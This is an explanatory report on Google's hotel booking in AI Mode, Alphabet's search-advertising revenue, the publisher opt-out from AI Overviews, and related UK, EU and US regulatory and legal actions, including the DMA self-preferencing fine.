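A hotel can sell a room on its own website or through an online travel agency, which keeps a commission. Either seller can reach the guest through an unpaid link or an ad. Google sells ad positions by auction, and advertisers usually pay for each click, whether or not the guest books.

Google has also let hotel advertisers pay only for completed stays, but it is withdrawing this option. Google's *About commissions (per stay) for hotel ads* describes the bidding method, under which the advertiser owes nothing if the guest cancels. An advertiser who pays per click is charged even if the person cancels or never books.

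The November screenshots that Schwartz published show a price of $158 on a hotel's own website and $170 on Expedia, which can illustrate how the money is divided. This example assumes that both prices are for the same room and that Expedia takes a 15% commission, though contracts between hotels and agencies are private and their rates vary. It also assumes that ads cost $1 per click and that one click in ten leads to a booking, which makes the ad cost $10 per booking. It ignores taxes and card fees.

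| How the guest books | Guest pays | Hotel keeps | Expedia keeps | Google receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel's website, unpaid link | $158 | $158 | – | $0 |
| Hotel's website, through the hotel's ad | $158 | $148 | – | $10 |
| Expedia, unpaid link | $170 | $144.50 | $25.50 | $0 |
| Expedia, through Expedia's ad | $170 | $144.50 | $15.50 | $10 |
| Expedia, "Continue on Google", if Google charges nothing | $170 | $144.50 | $25.50 | $0 |

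The hotel makes more from a direct booking even though the guest pays $12 less. It can spend up to $13.50 on advertising per direct booking before the Expedia sale becomes more profitable. At $1 per click, it needs at least one booking for every 13 or so clicks. A well-known chain may manage that easily. A small hotel whose ad attracts many clicks but few bookings may do better to pay Expedia's commission, which it owes only when a room sells.

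The last row shows what Google could lose. If a guest books through a free checkout instead of clicking Expedia's ad, Expedia keeps the $10 it would have paid Google. Google could recover the money by charging a fee, and a fee of about 6% of the room price would cost Expedia as much as the ad. Google could also sell ads around the hotel list in AI Mode.

### Does Google charge for bookings in AI Mode?

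Google's August announcement did not mention fees. James Byers, the product manager who later announced the feature, gave the closest thing to an answer from Google at a travel conference in November 2025. According to PhocusWire, he said that Google did not want many "commercial barriers" for sellers and expected a model similar to the existing one, but would adapt it if needed.

The existing model combines unpaid links with ads, so a similar model would involve no commission on the booking itself. But Byers described a plan nine months before the launch, and Google may have agreed to different terms with its ten partners since then.

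*Placement, not commission*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Hospitality Net, describes Universal Cart, a checkout Google had just announced, as taking no cut of sales, and the Universal Commerce Protocol behind it as free to use. The piece predates the launch of hotel booking, so it doesn't establish what hotel partners pay. Google also decides which sellers can use its checkout and where their offers appear, so a free protocol doesn't guarantee free access to Google's users.

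The piece argues that Google has little reason to want a commission. A company that sells rooms has to handle payments, fraud, disputed charges, cancellations and customer service. Google can avoid those costs by charging sellers for a place among the options the traveller considers. On this view, Google offers free checkout to keep travellers where it can sell those places. The author says that a paid tier for hotels is an inference and that Google has not announced one. The piece promotes a service that helps independent hotels sell through travel agents' reservation systems and that benefits if hotels worry about depending on Google.

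Commissions and payments for placement have overlapped in Google's hotel advertising. Under the per-stay method, a hotel bought an ad position but paid only after a guest had stayed, much as it would pay an agency. Google earned money from completed stays without becoming the merchant of record, and could do so again in AI Mode.

### The checkout Google closed in 2022

Google's earlier hotel checkout, "Book on Google", also left the sale to the hotel or agency. Google took no commission, according to Hospitality Today, and cited low use when it closed the service.

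Google may have dropped "Book on Google" because few people used it, as it offered guests little beyond a shorter form. Someone with a Booking.com or Hilton account could book there almost as quickly, with their details and loyalty number already saved. However, Google has not published usage figures, and the service earned no commission, which probably made it easier to drop.

The August version could make travellers more likely to finish a booking on Google than the old one did. By the time they see "Continue on Google", they may have spent several minutes describing what they want in AI Mode, and they would have to start again on another site. But it could make no difference if people use AI Mode to choose a hotel and then book with a company they know.

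Skift expects the first evidence to come from the partners' reports on their fourth-quarter bookings. It also asks whether agencies will connect less deeply to Google this time to protect their data.

### What hotels and travel agencies gain and lose

Hotel chains on the partner list can sell rooms in AI Mode without paying an agency. The guest also becomes the chain's own customer, which matters to companies that rely on loyalty programmes. In return, PPC Land points out, the chains give up the screen where the guest makes the final decision. A chain normally uses that screen to offer a better room or sign the guest up for its programme.

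Hotels also learn less about the guest. On its page for hotels, Google promises that they will keep all their customer data and "own the transaction". Skift reports that this data consists of the name, payment, number of guests and property. Suppose a traveller asks for a quiet hotel near a conference centre, rejects two because of their reviews, and picks the third for its free breakfast. The hotel receives a name and a payment but doesn't learn that the traveller chose it for the breakfast. Google does learn this, and could use it to improve its recommendations or ads.

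These accounts of the bargain come from trade journalists. Marriott, Hilton and the other chains may value it differently, and their figures would show whether the extra bookings make up for the lost information.

Three companies own the five online travel agencies on the list. Booking Holdings owns Booking.com and Priceline, Expedia Group owns Expedia and Hotels.com, and Trip.com Group owns Trip.com. All three buy ads from Google and also compete with it for travellers' attention. When Google said in November 2025 that it was working on booking, shares in Booking Holdings and Expedia fell by 4% to 7%. Jake Fuller, an analyst at the investment bank BTIG, called the risk "overstated", according to Skift.

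Booking Holdings sees recommending a hotel as the easy part. It is betting that the real value comes after an AI has suggested where to go, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction* (2026), published after the company's second-quarter results in August. The AI Mode checkout fits this strategy for now, because Booking.com still takes the payment and looks after the guest. It would fit less well if Google took over some of that work, as Byers has suggested it might.

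Skift reported in August that AI was helping people discover Expedia's offers but had not yet made them more likely to book, and that Google's feature could improve or worsen this. A checkout that appears as soon as the traveller has chosen might turn more of that interest into bookings. But if a hotel chain's own offer appears beside Expedia's at a lower price, Expedia could lose a booking it would have won on its own site, where the guest would not have seen the comparison.

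Independent hotels are in the weakest position. Until Google admits them from its waitlist, they can appear in the checkout only through an agency. In the example above, an independent hotel would receive $144.50 from the "Continue on Google" sale, while a chain selling the same room directly for $158 would keep all of it. Hospitality Today describes the partner list as a negotiated tier that Marriott can afford and most hotels can't. That may be true of access, but Google has published no entry fee, so the main expense could be the technical work of connecting.

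Advertising has also become harder for some small hotels. Google had let hotels run ads using room prices from third parties, but set 30 September 2026 as the last day for this. According to a Google help page, a hotel that wants to keep appearing in Google's hotel ads now has to supply its own prices, either through a technology company or by setting up an account. This favours hotels with staff or suppliers who can set this up. A hotel with a price feed may also be better prepared to join the AI Mode checkout later, though Google has not said that the feed will be enough.

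Google presents these changes as good for every seller. At the November conference, Byers called connecting people with "the right partner, the right price, the right time" the basis of Google's approach and promised to make the ecosystem as open as possible. Consistent with that promise, Google has since opened the draft hotel standard to anyone. But it has not given independent hotels a date for joining, and large chains and agencies are meanwhile gaining experience with the new checkout.

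### How ads work in AI answers

In ordinary Search, an advertiser can choose keywords such as "boutique hotel Lisbon", set a price for a click, and see which searches produced visits. This works less well in AI Mode, where a traveller might describe a long weekend near the water without using any of those words. Google addresses this with AI Max, an ad system that matches ads to what the person seems to want. Advertisers supply their offers and a budget, and Google's software decides which conversations suit those offers.

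Hospitality Net objects that hotels can no longer inspect how Google ranks them. A hotel bidding on keywords could see when it paid too much for a poor position and lower its bid. With AI Max, it sees what it spent and sold but has less idea why. Losing that control may be worth it for a small hotel that never had time to manage keywords, but it may be a bigger loss for an agency whose staff manage them all day.

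Google added several kinds of ad to its AI answers during 2026. PPC Land reports that shopping ads arrived in AI Mode on 11 February, with a small label separating sponsored listings from the rest of the answer. In April, Google merged its hotel and flight ads into a new type of search campaign. Hotel ads, property promotions and booking links could then appear in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google presented more formats for AI Mode at its advertising conference on 20 May.

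The latest changes came with Alphabet's results in late October. Google extended ads in AI Mode beyond its initial test in the United States, according to a report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). In the United States it is introducing "multi-turn" ads, which can appear as a conversation continues. Abu-Fadel's *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (2026) describes these as part of an effort to earn more from AI searches. They suit travel well, because a third question about hotels in Lisbon with a pool gives an advertiser much more to work with than a first question about where to go in October.

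Byers assured PhocusWire that AI Mode's hotel list has no paid placement. Google's April change seems to conflict with that assurance unless Google shows labelled ads elsewhere in the conversation. Google did not explain in its August announcement whether ads can appear next to the hotels a traveller can book.

### What Alphabet earns from Search

Alphabet's "Google Search & other" revenue, which is mostly advertising, was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 12% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Growth has slowed through the year. Pichai (2026) reported 19% for the first quarter in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, and later 17% for the second. The third quarter ended on 30 September and included only about five weeks of hotel booking and expanded AI Overviews, so neither could have had much effect on the total.

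Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that AI Mode's lower earnings contributed to the slowdown, along with currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reports that Google did not reveal how much less AI Mode earns. Schindler's statement about AI Mode does not show what Google earns from AI Overviews.

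Schindler was more hopeful about the future. He said many AI Mode queries come from people who are starting to decide what to buy, which gives advertisers a chance to reach them sooner. He also said most of the queries are "incremental", meaning people would not otherwise have made them on Google.

A new query adds to Google's income even if it earns very little, so AI Mode can reduce revenue only by replacing ordinary searches that would have earned more. Suppose that 60 of every 100 AI Mode queries are new and 40 replace ordinary searches. Google then comes out ahead only if an AI Mode query earns, on average, more than 40% as much as the searches it replaces. If only 20 are replacements, the threshold falls to 20%. Google hasn't disclosed the share of replacements or how much AI Mode queries earn, so outsiders can't tell whether AI Mode raises or lowers its revenue. Schindler named AI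 Mode as a cause of slower growth, which suggests that the replaced searches matter, even if they are a minority.

Alphabet's filing with US regulators shows that paid clicks rose by 8% in the third quarter from a year earlier and the average price of a click by 4%, which together account for the 12% growth (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose by 11% and prices also by 4%, so the slowdown came from clicks. Google's count includes ads in Gmail, Maps and its app store, so Search alone may have done better or worse.

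Paid clicks are still rising, and the field experiment on AI Overviews found no measurable change in sponsored clicks. These findings contrast with the argument in Landymore (2026), *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, that fewer people are seeing and clicking on search ads. Landymore also cites a New York Times report that correctly says Search fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. This happened because Google's cloud business doubled in a year. If cloud revenue had stayed flat, Search would have made up about 57% of the total, slightly more than the year before.

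The Times did find advertisers who are leaving. Marshall Evans, who places ads for small businesses, now spends $500 a month on search ads for one client, down from $2,000 a year earlier, and has moved the money to streaming services and Reddit. He complained that AI takes up too much of the results page. One client's budget is weak evidence about the whole market, but small advertisers could be the first to leave if AI answers push their ads out of sight.

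Publishers have less to gain from these new ads, because when Google answers a question itself, it can sell an ad beside the answer, while the publisher whose page supplied the facts loses the chance to show one. Google also places ads on other companies' websites and apps and shares the income with them. It showed 14% fewer of these ads in the third quarter than a year earlier, while the price per showing rose by 14%. Rijo adds that AdSense, the part of this business that serves websites, was shrinking, while the part that serves apps was growing. Fewer visits from Search would produce that pattern, but so would publishers moving to other ad systems, and Alphabet's figures do not separate the two.

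### Why is Google doing this?

Google's explanation is that people want AI answers. In October, Pichai said search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years and credited the company's AI investments. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones, and Abu-Fadel reports that about one in five involves voice, images or documents. People seem to be asking AI Mode things they would have struggled to type into the old search box. Travel also looks like a good fit, since more than 60% of travellers told Skift's research arm they had used AI at least occasionally to plan a trip.

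Query growth is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because Pichai did not give the growth rate or explain how Google counts a conversation. If each follow-up question counts as a query, a traveller comparing hotels in AI Mode could produce five queries for a task that would once have taken one search and a few clicks. The satisfaction ratings in the field experiment also provide little support for Google's explanation, but they do not rule out strong demand for AI Mode among people who choose it for complicated questions.

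ChatGPT and other assistants give Google a second reason. A traveller who plans a whole trip with another company's assistant may never search Google, which would then lose both the ad revenue and the chance to suggest a hotel. This would explain why Google accepts lower earnings from AI Mode, since it earns nothing from a query that goes to a rival.

Public evidence for this explanation is thin. Record query growth shows that assistants have not yet shrunk Google Search overall, but it doesn't show how many searches Google would have lost without AI Mode. In the experiment by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues, people limited to AI Mode turned to rival search engines more often, so pushing AI Mode too hard could drive away some of the users Google wants to keep. The threat from assistants may still have shaped Google's decisions, because a company can act on a threat before it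 appears in the data.

Short-term advertising income doesn't explain Google's push toward AI Mode well. Google earns less from an AI Mode query than from an ordinary one, yet the follow-up box under an expanded AI Overview sends people straight into AI Mode. Alphabet's shares fell by about 12.6% the day after the October results as investors noticed the cost.

The case for advertising is stronger over several years. Google spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other equipment in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its spending exceeded the cash its business brought in by $9.1 billion, so it needs AI products that make money. It has gradually added ads to AI Mode throughout 2026, and advertisers value the queries Schindler described, which come from people who have not yet decided what to buy.

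The three motives support one another. Google needs people to like AI Mode so that they don't leave for ChatGPT, and it needs them to stay so that it can sell ads there later. The evidence best fits the view that Google is giving up some income now to remain the first place people go to search. Hotel booking also fits this view, since Google appears to charge no commission on bookings and has kept ads out of the hotel ranking. Adding sponsored hotels to that ranking or charging a fee on each booking would be the clearest sign that Google had started trying to earn back the income it gave up.

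## Can publishers keep their content out of AI answers?

A publisher can now keep its content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode and still appear in ordinary search results, using a control that Google began testing in June 2026. But Google can still answer the same questions with material from other sites, so a publisher that opts out alone loses its links in AI answers and regains few of the visits it lost to them.

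### What refusal cost before 2026

The most drastic way for a publisher to opt out was to block Googlebot, the crawler that collects web pages for both Google's ordinary results and its AI answers. A site that did so lost its place in both, though Google might still list a page's address without a description.

Publishers could take the milder step of limiting snippets, the short extracts that appear under links. A "nosnippet" tag stopped Google from showing an extract of a page and from using the page's text in AI Overviews. The page could keep its place in the results, but searchers saw only its title, while rival pages had full descriptions. Publishers could also cap the length of the extract or mark single passages as off limits, which kept more of the description but left more text available to Google.

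Google offered one control, Google-Extended, that did not harm a site in ordinary search. It covers AI products outside Search, such as the Gemini app, so it did not keep content out of AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) says that until June, publishers faced a stark choice between accepting the AI features and losing visibility in conventional search.

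### How the opt-out control works

Google announced the new control on 3 June 2026. Site owners can find it in Search Console's settings, under "Search generative AI", according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. They can include or exclude each property, Google's term for a site registered there. Google includes every property by default.

If the owner opts out, Google stops linking to the site in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, its feed of suggested articles. It also stops using the site for grounding, which means giving the model retrieved pages to draw on as it writes. The site stays in the ordinary results and in the rest of Discover. The control does not apply to the Gemini app, as 9to5Google noted, so a publisher that wants to stay out of Gemini too must also use Google-Extended.

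Google began with a group of British sites. By early September, Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* was reporting that the control was becoming available worldwide.

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* promises that the control "will not be used as a ranking signal" outside Google's AI features. In Britain this is also a legal duty, but elsewhere publishers mostly have to rely on Google's promise. Agarwal and Sen warn that a site that leaves AI Overviews could slip down the ordinary results even if Google keeps its promise. This could happen if appearing in AI Overviews helps a site's ordinary ranking over time, which nobody has shown.

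News sites have another reason to hesitate before opting out. An AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box, the row of headlines that brings many of them readers. *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) cites a report that sites that opt out could lose their place in that box when it appears inside an AI Overview. Google has not confirmed this.

### One site's choice

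Suppose a gardening site ranks first for "when to prune hydrangeas", which people search for 10,000 times a month. Google shows an AI Overview at the top of the page that cites the site. The table uses the click rates for the first organic result in Agarwal and Sen's experiment (0.12 per search with the AI Overview, 0.23 without) and assumes that the citation brings another 100 clicks.

| What happens | Clicks on the ordinary link | Clicks on the citation | Total |
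|---|---|---|---|
| The site stays in | 1,200 | 100 | 1,300 |
| The site leaves alone, and Google writes the AI Overview from other sites | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| So many sites leave that Google shows no AI Overview | 2,300 | 0 | 2,300 |

If only this site opts out, it loses 100 visits and gains nothing, because searchers still see an AI answer above its link. The loss might be smaller, since some people who would have clicked the citation may click the ordinary link instead. The website that opted out to measure its AI traffic may also have had more clicks on its regular listings, according to Southern.

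If every good source left, the site would gain 1,000 visits. But as long as Google can find enough material elsewhere, each site does better by staying. If nine of ten gardening sites leave, the tenth may get all the citations. Publishers would have to act together to get the result in the last row, and an agreement among competitors to withhold their content could raise problems under competition law.

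Even if publishers withdrew en masse, Google might still show an AI summary. Its models have already learned a great deal about hydrangeas, and the September audit of health answers found that those without citations scored about as well as those with them. A boycott would hurt Google more on subjects that change or that few sites cover, such as last night's election results or a magazine's own laboratory tests of washing machines. Agarwal and Sen also warn that if many high-quality publishers withdrew, the AI answers could get worse, which would also harm the people who rely on them.

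### Who might still want to leave

By the same arithmetic, a site that gets little from its citations loses little by opting out. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* commented in June that the lost AI traffic "shouldn't be much of a loss".

Some publishers also have reasons besides clicks to keep their content out. A newspaper that charges for its analysis may not want Google to give away the conclusion, even if a weaker version from another site appears instead. A medical charity may prefer to stay out of a summary that could garble its advice and cite it as the source. A publisher with exclusive material is closer to the last row of the table than the gardening site is, at least until rivals repeat what it found.

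The control may also help publishers negotiate. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator that ordered Google to offer such a control, argues in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the option to leave improves publishers' position in seeking deals with Google. The option also gives Google more reason to ensure that publishers benefit from staying. Google told the regulator that because publishers can leave over systematic factual errors, it has every incentive to fix them.

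A publisher that threatens to leave AI Overviews has some leverage if Google cannot easily replace its reporting, while a site with a good but ordinary page on pruning has almost none. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are now so prominent that they could not realistically leave.

### What Google tells sites about their AI traffic

Until this month, publishers had to make the choice without knowing how many visits they were risking, because the June reports counted only impressions, which are appearances of a site's links in AI features (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026).

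On 1 December, Google started adding clicks and click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) to Search Console. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that sites would also get "query groups", which sort searches into topics, and their share of AI impressions. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) said that neither was available yet that day. Google does not show individual searches because, it says, so many are unique that listing them could compromise people's privacy.

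Google published two claims with the new data. The first was that its AI features send billions of clicks to the web every week. If "billions" means two billion, that is about three and a half clicks a month for each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews. The figure also doesn't account for the clicks people would have made without the AI answers, so it cannot show whether websites gain or lose traffic.

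The second claim was that, among sites whose links appear in AI features every day, half have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall, which means the other half do not. A site with a high rate can still lose visits, because the rate doesn't show how many people read the answer without clicking on any site.

Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, compared Google's claim with figures for several sites. On most of them, the click-through rate was lower in AI features than in Search overall. Between the two periods compared, AI impressions in Search rose on every site, while the click-through rate fell on most. In Discover, AI features made up a large part of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks. Wilson-Beales cautions that these sites are not a fair sample of the web.

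The reports have other gaps:

- They combine AI Overviews with AI Mode, so a site cannot tell which of the two sent a reader.
- Google's help pages do not explain whether a click on a Top Stories headline inside an AI Overview counts as an AI click. If it does, some healthy rates may owe little to the AI answer.
- Outside software cannot yet collect the figures automatically, so publishers have to view or export them by hand.

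Wilson-Beales suggests that publishers deciding whether to opt out add up their AI clicks from Search and Discover. The total is the traffic at stake, though a site would lose less if some readers then arrived through ordinary results. This method would count the gardening site's 100 citation clicks but not the other 1,000, which never happened and so were never recorded.

### What the UK requires

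In October 2025, the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct without first proving that the company broke the law. The CMA began consulting on its proposals on 28 January 2026 (CMA, *Consultation*, 2026) and imposed the final requirement on 3 June, the day Google announced its control. Chan (2026) reported that the regulator called the requirement a "world first".

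Under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must offer a control, explain how it uses publishers' content in AI, attribute that content clearly, and give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with it, including impressions, clicks and click-through rates. Most of the requirement came into force on 3 December, six months after publication and two days after Google began to add the click data.

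The British rules go further than the control Google announced in June. They cover grounding and also training, including fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular job. They also require Google to let publishers withhold individual folders and pages, so a newspaper could withhold its investigations and leave its recipes in. Google has until March 2027 to offer the page-by-page choice.

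Google must not rank or display a site differently in ordinary results because the site used the control. It also must not retaliate in other countries. The protection covers publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI answers shown to people in the UK.

The requirement has gaps. Google does not have to remove what its models learned from a site before the site opted out. It may not bypass an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, but it may use open-source datasets that contain the same pages. Publishers, including the Financial Times and the Guardian's owner, objected to this exception, but the CMA kept it, reasoning that anyone can use such datasets.

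Google objected that page-level choices would force it to crawl sites repeatedly, but the regulator said it had seen no evidence of this. Google also argued against separate controls for grounding and training in products outside Search. It warned that publishers would free-ride by allowing grounding to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes AI products possible. The regulator left Google-Extended as a single control for those products.

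Many publishers had asked for a more drastic measure that would require Google to use separate crawlers for ordinary search and AI. A site could then block the AI crawler instead of trusting Google to respect a setting. The CMA judged that this would work about as well as better controls but cost much more. It pointed out that Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, so a second crawler on that scale would burden websites too. Under either system, someone would still have to check how Google uses the pages it crawls.

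It also rejected separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode because it saw no clear evidence that publishers needed them and thought they would complicate the controls. Some publishers had wanted to leave AI Mode but stay in AI Overviews because of their prominence.

The regulator will watch how many publishers use the control and whether Google starts paying for content. For the first year, Google must send the regulator a report every six months, including data on the use of each control. The regulator expects to make Google publish a summary, which could be the first public evidence of how many sites have opted out.

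### The European investigation

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation on 9 December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. It is examining whether Google pays publishers properly for work used in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and whether they can refuse that use without losing their search traffic. Unlike the British regulator, the Commission must establish that Google broke the law before it can impose a remedy against the company's will. A fine could reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

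Google's new control bears on the second question because publishers can now opt out of AI answers and stay in Search. The Commission has been trying to find out whether that choice is real. In July, it asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they planned to use the control and what would persuade them to, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode.

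Replies to the Commission were due on 28 August, the day Google's confirmation of expanded AI Overviews became public, so publishers could hardly have taken the change into account. The expansion pushes down the ordinary link, which is all a site keeps if it opts out. The Commission has not published the replies.

Five French organisations have since added a complaint. In a statement dated 29 October, they said they would present the Commission with evidence gathered since Google launched its AI answers in France on 22 July. They represent magazines, specialist titles, independent news sites, other online publishers and digital marketing businesses. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the magazine union alone has 80 member companies with 220 online titles.

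The groups say that publishers depend on Google to reach their readers, while Google uses their articles in features that are likely to replace visits to their sites. They also say publishers have no effective control over this, even though the opt-out was by then available worldwide. Rijo notes that the public statement contains no traffic figures, names no affected sites and cites no article of EU law. The groups have not published the complaint, so outsiders cannot judge whether its evidence goes beyond what the click experiments already showed. The complaint still matters as a sign of how widely French publishers share the grievance.

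The investigation was still open at the end of October. The Commission could bring formal charges (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026), but it has announced none. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that a separate EU decision in July 2026, under the Digital Markets Act, made no finding on AI Overviews.

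Agarwal and Sen's experiment could help show harm in the European case, but it would not settle the case. The researchers stress that they did not define a market or test whether Google shut out competitors, and that their results do not establish an antitrust violation.

### The American lawsuits

In the United States, publishers have sued Google. Chegg, which sells homework help, filed suit in federal court in Washington, D.C., in February 2025. Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, sued in the same court that September. Both suits relied on the court's August 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search.

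Their central argument is that Google requires publishers to supply material for AI answers that keep visitors away, as a condition of receiving visitors from Search. Lawyers call this reciprocal dealing, and it can break antitrust law when a monopolist imposes it. Penske said in its complaint that AI Overviews appeared on about a fifth of the Google searches that linked to its sites. It also said that by the end of 2024, its income from affiliate links, which pay a site when a reader buys something, had fallen by more than a third from its peak. Google called Penske's claims meritless.

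The Arkansas newspaper publisher Helena World Chronicle filed an earlier, broader case in December 2023, a proposed class action over Google's use of news content, including in the experimental predecessor of AI Overviews.

The companies filed those claims before Google offered an opt-out. A site can now opt out of just the AI use of its content, which helps Google argue against a court order restricting its future conduct, but helps much less against claims for losses before June 2026. The publishers can also argue that opting out is of little use if the AI answer appears anyway.

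Publishers can also turn to copyright law. When American courts decide whether a use is "fair", they consider, among other factors, whether it replaces the original in the market. Agarwal and Sen think the lost clicks could be relevant to that factor. But a court would also have to decide whether an AI Overview copies protected expression or only facts, which copyright does not protect, and the experiment did not address this.

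### Links, payments and licences

The main objection to the opt-out is that it gives publishers a say over their content but doesn't bring back their readers. Other proposals therefore aim to increase publishers' traffic or revenue.

One remedy is to make the links in AI answers more prominent. This could help readers who want to check a claim, and the British rules already require clear attribution. But readers who are satisfied with the answer would still have no reason to click. Google told the CMA that strict attribution rules could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources and might reduce clicks. The regulator then dropped a guideline that would have had Google identify every source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Agarwal and Sen argue that any such remedy should depend on both whether the links exist and whether people are likely to use them.

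Google could also pay a site for each citation. In the gardening example, the site loses 1,000 visits a month to the AI Overview. If each visit earns 2 cents from advertising, the loss is $20, and a fee of a fifth of a cent for each of the 10,000 times the answer appears would cover it. Agarwal and Sen see payment per citation as a possible intermediate step, but they object that a visit is worth more than the advertising revenue it brings in. Some visitors subscribe, sign up for a newsletter or remember the site's name, and the site learns what its readers want. A site would also receive nothing if its work shaped the answer but Google left out its link.

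Under a licence, Google would instead pay an agreed sum to use a publisher's content. That could support expensive reporting even when few people click on it. But most small publishers cannot negotiate, so the money and visibility could go to companies that are already powerful. A publisher that lived on such payments would also depend more on Google. Agarwal and Sen suggest this may explain why Reddit has hesitated to renew its licensing deal.

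Some respondents to the British consultation wanted the law to make up for publishers' weak bargaining position. Several asked for an opt-in, so that Google would need a publisher's consent before using its content in AI. Two others, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, proposed mandatory licensing, partly because of the EU's experience with its 2019 copyright directive. The directive gave press publishers the right to refuse the use of their work or demand a fee, but in Davies and Cohen's account, Google's stronger bargaining position undermined that right. Mandatory licensing would avoid this problem only if someone other than Google set the price, and that person would have to decide how much different kinds of content are worth, such as a gardening page and a war report.

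DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The regulator is waiting to see whether the control leads to deals. It has said it will bring forward further measures if publishers need them to get a fair exchange of value with Google.

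## Do competition rules let Google put its own travel services first?

In the EU, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets duties for the largest platforms, bars Google from ranking its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule with hotels, flights and several other services. The Commission made no finding in that decision about AI Mode, where Google offers hotel booking only in the United States. The American remedies against Google contain no rule like the DMA's.

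### What Article 6(5) forbids

Article 6(5) of the DMA, quoted in Near Media's *Google and Booking*, bans self-preferencing. A gatekeeper may not treat its own services and products "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar ones from third parties, and its ranking terms must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Commission designates companies as gatekeepers because businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. It designated Alphabet in September 2023 for eight services, including Search, and the ban has applied since 7 March 2024. Unlike in an ordinary antitrust case, the Commission does not have to prove that the conduct harmed competition.

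The Commission applies a three-part test, according to Rijo, who went through the 153-page decision. The test is met if Google offers a service that is separate from its search engine but appears in or beside the search results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own service better than theirs.

The first part is the hardest to apply, because a box of hotels could be either a separate service or just a way to display search results. The Commission starts from the EU's legal definition of a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results where they can find related information. When people search for something to buy or book, a box becomes a separate service once they can filter and compare competing offers in it to start a transaction. For other searches, a box becomes a separate service once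 people can use it for something besides searching, such as translating a phrase.

A box can also count as a separate service because of where its content comes from. Google's sports results mostly use data licensed from a particular group of suppliers rather than data found by searching the web. Google's solitaire game doesn't come from any website, since Google wrote it.

### What the Commission decided in July

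The Commission adopted its decision on 23 July 2026. It released the full text on 3 September, according to MLex's *EU publishes text of Google sanction under self-preferencing rules* (2026). The Commission found that Google had favoured nine of its own services: shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, Google Maps, translations, sports results and games.

According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google displayed its own services more prominently than similar services, for instance at the top of the page or with enhanced visuals and filters. The finding therefore covers how a result looks as well as where it appears. A booking site could have the first organic result and still be at a disadvantage if Google's own hotel box had photos and filters and the site's link did not.

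According to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), Google reported in March 2024 that its results already complied, and repeated this a year later without having made further changes. The Commission opened its investigation on 25 March 2024 and sent Google its preliminary findings on 19 March 2025.

The €460 million fine equals 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, according to Rijo, and covers a 28-month breach. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, or 20% for repeat infringements. News reports often give the total as €890 million because the Commission also fined Google €430 million that day over its app store.

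The Commission also ordered Google to treat other companies' services in its results fairly and without discrimination compared with its own. Google had 60 days to comply, until 21 September. If it missed that deadline, it could face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. PPC Land (2026) considers these penalties a much stronger constraint than the fine.

### A search for hotels in Paris

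For a search such as "hotels in Paris", Google's older layout took people directly into Google Hotels, its own comparison service, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hotel Search Updates In EU Based On DMA*. The Commission treated Google Hotels as more than a set of web results because it helped people compare competing offers and start a booking. Booking.com and Expedia do the same job and also appear in Google's results. The Commission found that Google gave its own service more prominence, which met the last part of the three-part test for a breach.

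Google changed the layout shortly before the deadline. *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (Southern, 2026) reported on 9 September that the new layout covered searches for hotels, flights, transport and products. *Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026) explained that services such as Booking.com and Expedia could now appear before Google's own.

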